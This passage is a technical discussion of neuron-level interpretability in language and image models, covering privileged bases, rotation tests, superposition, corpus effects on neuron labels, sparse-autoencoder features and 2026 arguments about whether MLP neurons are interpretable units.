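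The same trick fails for MLP neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees as above, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) instead. The axes therefore affect what the network computes. Researchers call such axes a *privileged basis*, and Gurnee and colleagues probe MLP neurons for this reason. They see no reason to expect properties to line up with the axes of layer outputs, apart from quirks of optimization. A privileged basis makes meaningful neurons more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

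Units in the older recurrent networks are privileged too, because each passes through its own gate and squashing function. So the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found and the two number units that Lakretz and colleagues found are not precedents for single meaningful dimensions in BERT's layer outputs.

### The rotation test on image networks

Bau and colleagues used a rotation to test whether the labels from Network Dissection reflect anything specific to individual units. Earlier work had found that random combinations of units were as interpretable as the units themselves. If that were true in general, rotating the axes would change which concepts have a detector but not how many do.

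In one experiment, researchers took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, applied a rotation drawn uniformly at random, and again labelled the units with concepts. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the size of the rotation. The rotated layer can discriminate between scenes exactly as well as the original, because the next layer can undo the rotation. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, repeats the full rotation on networks trained on scenes and on objects, and reports a significant drop in both.

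In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested whether the nonlinearity is responsible. They prove that a linear change made before a ReLU has an equivalent after it only if the change consists of reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number, which rules out a general rotation. They then ran the rotation test on three image networks. In a standard ResNet-50, where a ReLU follows the output of each residual block, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units. In a version trained without that ReLU, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks a nonlinearity there, rotation increased the number of interpretable units.

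A transformer layer, like a residual block, adds its result to a running total, and the transformer applies no ReLU to that total. Transformer layer outputs are therefore more like those of the two networks where rotation didn't reduce the number of interpretable units. Those networks, which lacked the final nonlinearity, also had far fewer interpretable units on any axes, so the lack of a drop doesn't mean every direction was meaningful.

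### What follows for counts on layer outputs

None of the BERT-era rankings described earlier compares neurons with random directions using grammatical tags. The closest experiment in language made the comparison on BERT's final layer, but used human judgement instead of tags.

A comparison on subject–verb agreement shows how much the choice of axes can matter. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied Llama 3.1 8B on sentence beginnings such as *The secretaries near the cars*, where the model should prefer *have* over *has*. They used 300 pairs of singular and plural beginnings for each of four sentence structures to estimate how much each unit affects this preference, then tested the highest-scoring units on 40 new pairs. If the selected units are a good set, the model should keep its preference when all the other units are set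 to their average activations, and lose it when the selected units are set to theirs.

The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were MLP neurons than when they were coordinates of the MLP block's output. The output is a weighted sum of those neurons, so both kinds of unit describe the same computation. Arora and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the neurons' privileged basis. With a better method of estimating effects, a set of about 200 MLP neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. They counted a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

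Mueller and colleagues found that agreement over a distance seems to involve most of XGLM. Some of that apparent spread may come from using individual neurons as the axes, although the models and methods also differ.

Even completely arbitrary axes can produce results that look like concentration. Suppose a property lies along a single random direction in a space of 768 dimensions, separates two equally common labels by four standard deviations along that direction, and has equal, independent noise in every dimension. A linear probe would then reach about these accuracies:

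| Dimensions | Best dimensions | Random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 54% |
| 35 | 85% | 67% |
| 100 | 92% | 76% |
| 768 | 98% | 98% |

The best dimensions clearly outperform random ones even though no axis here has any special meaning, because a random direction is slightly closer to some axes than to others. Outperforming random neurons is therefore not enough to show that a property belongs to particular layer-output dimensions. However, the two BERT dimensions that separate most English present-tense verbs from past-tense ones seem to do better than the 63% in the table, so tense may be partly aligned with the axes.

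A researcher could test whether the original axes are special without rerunning the language model, by multiplying the saved activations by a random rotation, ranking the new coordinates, and repeating this for several rotations. If a probe for part of speech needed 400 dimensions on the original axes and 1,200 after rotation, the original axes would be special. If it needed 400 both times, 400 would just be the number of arbitrary coordinates the probe needs, and the identities of the selected neurons would mean little. Comparisons between properties would be more reliable than the absolute counts, since the axes are the same for both properties.

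This objection applies less to interventions. If shifting 50 layer-output dimensions changes a verb's tense, the combined shift is a direction that affects tense, even if none of those dimensions is meaningful alone.

### Dimensions with extreme values

In many trained transformers, a few layer-output dimensions have values far larger than the rest on nearly every token. This is evidence that the axes aren't entirely arbitrary. In a model with 768 dimensions, randomly rotating the axes would spread a value of 40 across all of them, typically about 1.4 in each, and no dimension would stand out. One possible cause of the large values is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adapts its step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Another is the learned scales in layer normalization.

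A dimension with a large standard deviation can rank highly without being informative. Suppose dimension A has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to tense, while dimension B has a standard deviation of 0.5 and its average differs by 0.5 between past and present verbs. With 200 verbs in each tense, the difference between A's two averages has a standard deviation of 1 from sampling noise alone, so A will outrank B by mean difference more often than not.

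More data reduces this noise. With 20,000 verbs in each tense, the standard deviation falls to 0.1, and B almost always ranks first. But small real differences remain. If A varies slightly with a word's position in the sentence, and past-tense verbs tend to come earlier, the difference between A's averages for the two tenses may be large compared with B's.

Probes with weight penalties can also favour dimensions like A, and normalizing corrects this for both methods. Correlation, average precision, and intersection over union with a separate threshold for each neuron don't depend on scale.

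Normalizing before ranking doesn't stop a dimension with large values from distorting a later intervention. If a dimension stays near 40 whatever the tense, setting it to zero still changes the vector much more than zeroing an ordinary dimension does. The damage could make a whole set of "tense neurons" look important because of one dimension that carries no information about tense. A random control set will usually miss that dimension, so a fair control should match the size of the change as well as the number of neurons.

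### Several meanings in one neuron

Even on privileged axes, many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) argued that, because of such mixtures, the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding.

The usual explanation is *superposition*. A model that needs to represent more features than it has neurons can give each feature its own combination of neurons and use each neuron in many combinations. This causes interference, because a neuron that fires for one feature is also partial evidence for others.

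Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in Pythia with 21 compounds, such as *social security* and *prime factors*, whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. They searched for neurons that fire on the whole compound but not when either word is paired with a different one. For every compound, they found many individual neurons whose activations separated the two cases almost perfectly.

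On a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a great many unrelated phrases. One neuron in an early layer of the smallest model responds to *factors* in *prime factors* and to *International Coven*. When Gurnee and colleagues recorded its activations on ten billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest were on a fragment of German words that begin with *Schönhe*. Someone who saw only those 20 examples would have a simple but very incomplete account of the neuron.

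Three neurons in one layer each fire on *social security* and on many other phrases, but the sum of their activations separates *social security* almost perfectly from everything else in the text.

A simplified calculation shows why several neurons together can identify a phrase when one neuron can't. If a layer has to recognise 100,000 phrases and each neuron fires on a random 1% of them, a neuron that fires on *social security* also fires on about 1,000 other phrases. The chance that another phrase activates three given neurons is one in a million, so on average only 0.1 other phrases do. Phrases suit this scheme because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so different phrases don't interfere with each other directly.

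Gurnee and colleagues argue that neurons built for this purpose should have large input weights and strongly negative biases, so that they stay off unless several pieces of evidence agree. They found this pattern mostly in the first quarter of the layers. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seem to have one meaning, such as one for French text and another for code in the programming language Go. Zeroing a single French neuron raised the smallest model's loss on French by 8% and barely affected other text, but zeroing one neuron in the largest model raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. It is hard to prove that even these neurons have only one meaning, since the French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and a random sample could easily miss a very rare second meaning.

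Superposition may be less of a problem for grammar than for phrases. Work on small artificial networks suggests that the most common and useful features get dedicated neurons, while rarer ones share neurons. Tense and number are needed in almost every sentence, so they are better candidates for dedicated neurons than the phrase *social security*.

Researchers still disagree about how much superposition there is and where it occurs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the vector that passes between layers but not in MLP neurons. One argument is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Another is that the vector between layers needs compression much more, because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons (768 against 3,072 in BERT-base) and has to carry information from every earlier layer. If Linsefors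 is right, the dimensions of a layer's output have both problems, arbitrary axes and superposition.

### One neuron on four corpora

A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on the text a researcher uses. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied layer-output dimensions in BERT-base's final layer. They used the vector of a special token at the start of each sentence, which researchers often treat as a summary of the sentence. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences with the highest activations in each of four text collections.

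The sentences that activate neuron 221 most strongly differ from one collection to the next. Among questions from the website Quora, they are about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they begin with dates and describe historical events. In novels, they describe people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

To test how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They didn't know whether the sentences in a set had the highest activations or were chosen at random.

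| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. The table is also the closest thing to a rotation test in BERT, and random directions did as well as neurons. This fits the view that the axes of layer outputs aren't special, but the sample was small and the patterns were loose ("sentences about nature"), so the result can't rule out a difference between neurons and random directions for something as precise as tense.

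Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences from the four collections occupy separate regions of the space, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore a different group of similar sentences in each collection. Annotators can also see patterns that aren't there.

Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word's frequency steadily rises or falls as a neuron's activation increases. It did for 27.0% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but for only 7.4% in both, close to the 6.1% expected if the results for the two collections were independent. Still, in about four fifths of the shared cases the frequency changed in the same direction, compared with half by chance, so some of the relationships are general.

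Rankings from annotated text are less likely to mislead than a reading of ten sentences with extreme activations, because they use every word in the corpus. But the choice of corpus can still distort them. The Penn Treebank is newspaper text, where past-tense verbs often report company results and present-tense verbs often appear in quotations. A neuron that responds to topic could rank highly for tense there but fail to predict tense in novels. Splitting one corpus into training and test data doesn't reveal this problem, since both parts cover the same topics. A better test would rank neurons on one kind of text and then measure how well the top neurons predict the same tags on another. Universal Dependencies makes this test possible because it applies a single annotation scheme to several genres.

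### Sparse-autoencoder features as units

If the axes of a layer output are arbitrary, a researcher can learn better ones. A sparse autoencoder computes a larger set of features from the vector $x$,

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

and then reconstructs $x$ from them. Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ contains one learned direction per feature, $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and $g$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. If we rotated the layer output, the autoencoder could learn rotated directions and produce the same features, so it doesn't depend on the original axes. Any ranking method in the earlier sections can take the features as columns in place of neurons.

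In their agreement experiment, Arora and colleagues compared MLP neurons directly with autoencoder features. They used existing autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B with eight times as many features as the vectors have dimensions. With integrated gradients, the method that Saki Norouzi and colleagues used, the same performance required somewhat fewer features than MLP neurons. This gap closed with the second method, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations and then calculates the effect in a single step. Their results on two Gemma 2 models support the same conclusions.

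Earlier comparisons with learned features may have made neurons look worse than they are by using coordinates of the MLP's output as the "neurons". That output has no privileged basis, so its coordinates were a weak baseline.

Features also have drawbacks that neurons don't. An autoencoder reconstructs the vector imperfectly, and the error can contain information the model uses. Arora and colleagues count this error as a unit in the feature sets, although nobody can interpret it. Features can also split into narrower ones, or fail to fire where a more specific feature fires instead. A plural feature might stay off on *children*, for example, if another feature already covers that word. A ranking would then make plurality look more distributed than it is.

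The better unit may depend on the property. For agreement, features and MLP neurons are about equally good. For two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the strongest activations of transcoder features were much more specific than those of neurons, as expected under superposition.

### The 2026 case for neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the classic examples of neurons with unrelated meanings. In the part of the essay on language models, Cammarata studies MLP neurons and treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate *poles*, since each can have its own role. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

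The percentage depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters *iy*, then *diy*, and finally *do it yourself*, which doesn't contain *iy* at all. Cammarata treats this as a single concept that branched, but a stricter reader might count two. The percentage also changes with how many weak activations the audit includes, and Cammarata presents it as a rough guide.

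The evidence from vision is more concrete. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network on the same data, with the same number of parameters but newer architectural improvements, and reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. In versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things. If this holds in general, mixed neurons are a fault of particular architectures, not an unavoidable result of limited space. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The same news report quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's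 essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, gives more systematic evidence from MLP neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, text that activates a neuron from random text. Random text is an easy comparison, though, so a description such as "verbs" could pass this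 test for a neuron that responds only to past-tense verbs.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the zeroing experiment on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left one expert that is always active untouched. Counting that expert raises the share their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Most neurons can therefore be negligible on a given token while a full account of the prediction still involves a great many.

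Shone and Dunlap, who worked at Anthropic, considered the question in terms of neurons' outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026). An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the layer output, so it can fire in very different contexts and still contribute the same thing each time. They give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name *John* both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated meanings if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output.

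They tested their account by switching off neurons and moving neurons' outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a neuron with a clear meaning isn't always the best predictor of a category.

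All this work strengthens the case for ranking MLP neurons, but not for ranking the layer-output dimensions behind the counts for BERT, XLNet and multilingual BERT, which have neither a nonlinearity of their own nor a single fixed output vector. The percentages also come from free-form descriptions of what neurons do, and a neuron with one clear function can still match no grammatical tag. The *John* neuron matches none, for example, because no tag in the Penn or Universal Dependencies schemes separates *John* from other names.

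A neuron's positive and negative poles complicate rankings of newer models. In the gated MLP blocks of models such as Llama and Qwen, activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Suppose a neuron averages 3 on past-tense verbs, −3 on prices, and near zero elsewhere. Ranking neurons for numerals by absolute weight or absolute mean difference could select this neuron without showing that its negative activations are responsible. Zeroing the neuron to test its role in numerals would also remove its signal for past tense. Splitting each neuron into two columns before ranking, one for positive activations and one for the size of negative ones, would separate the two roles.
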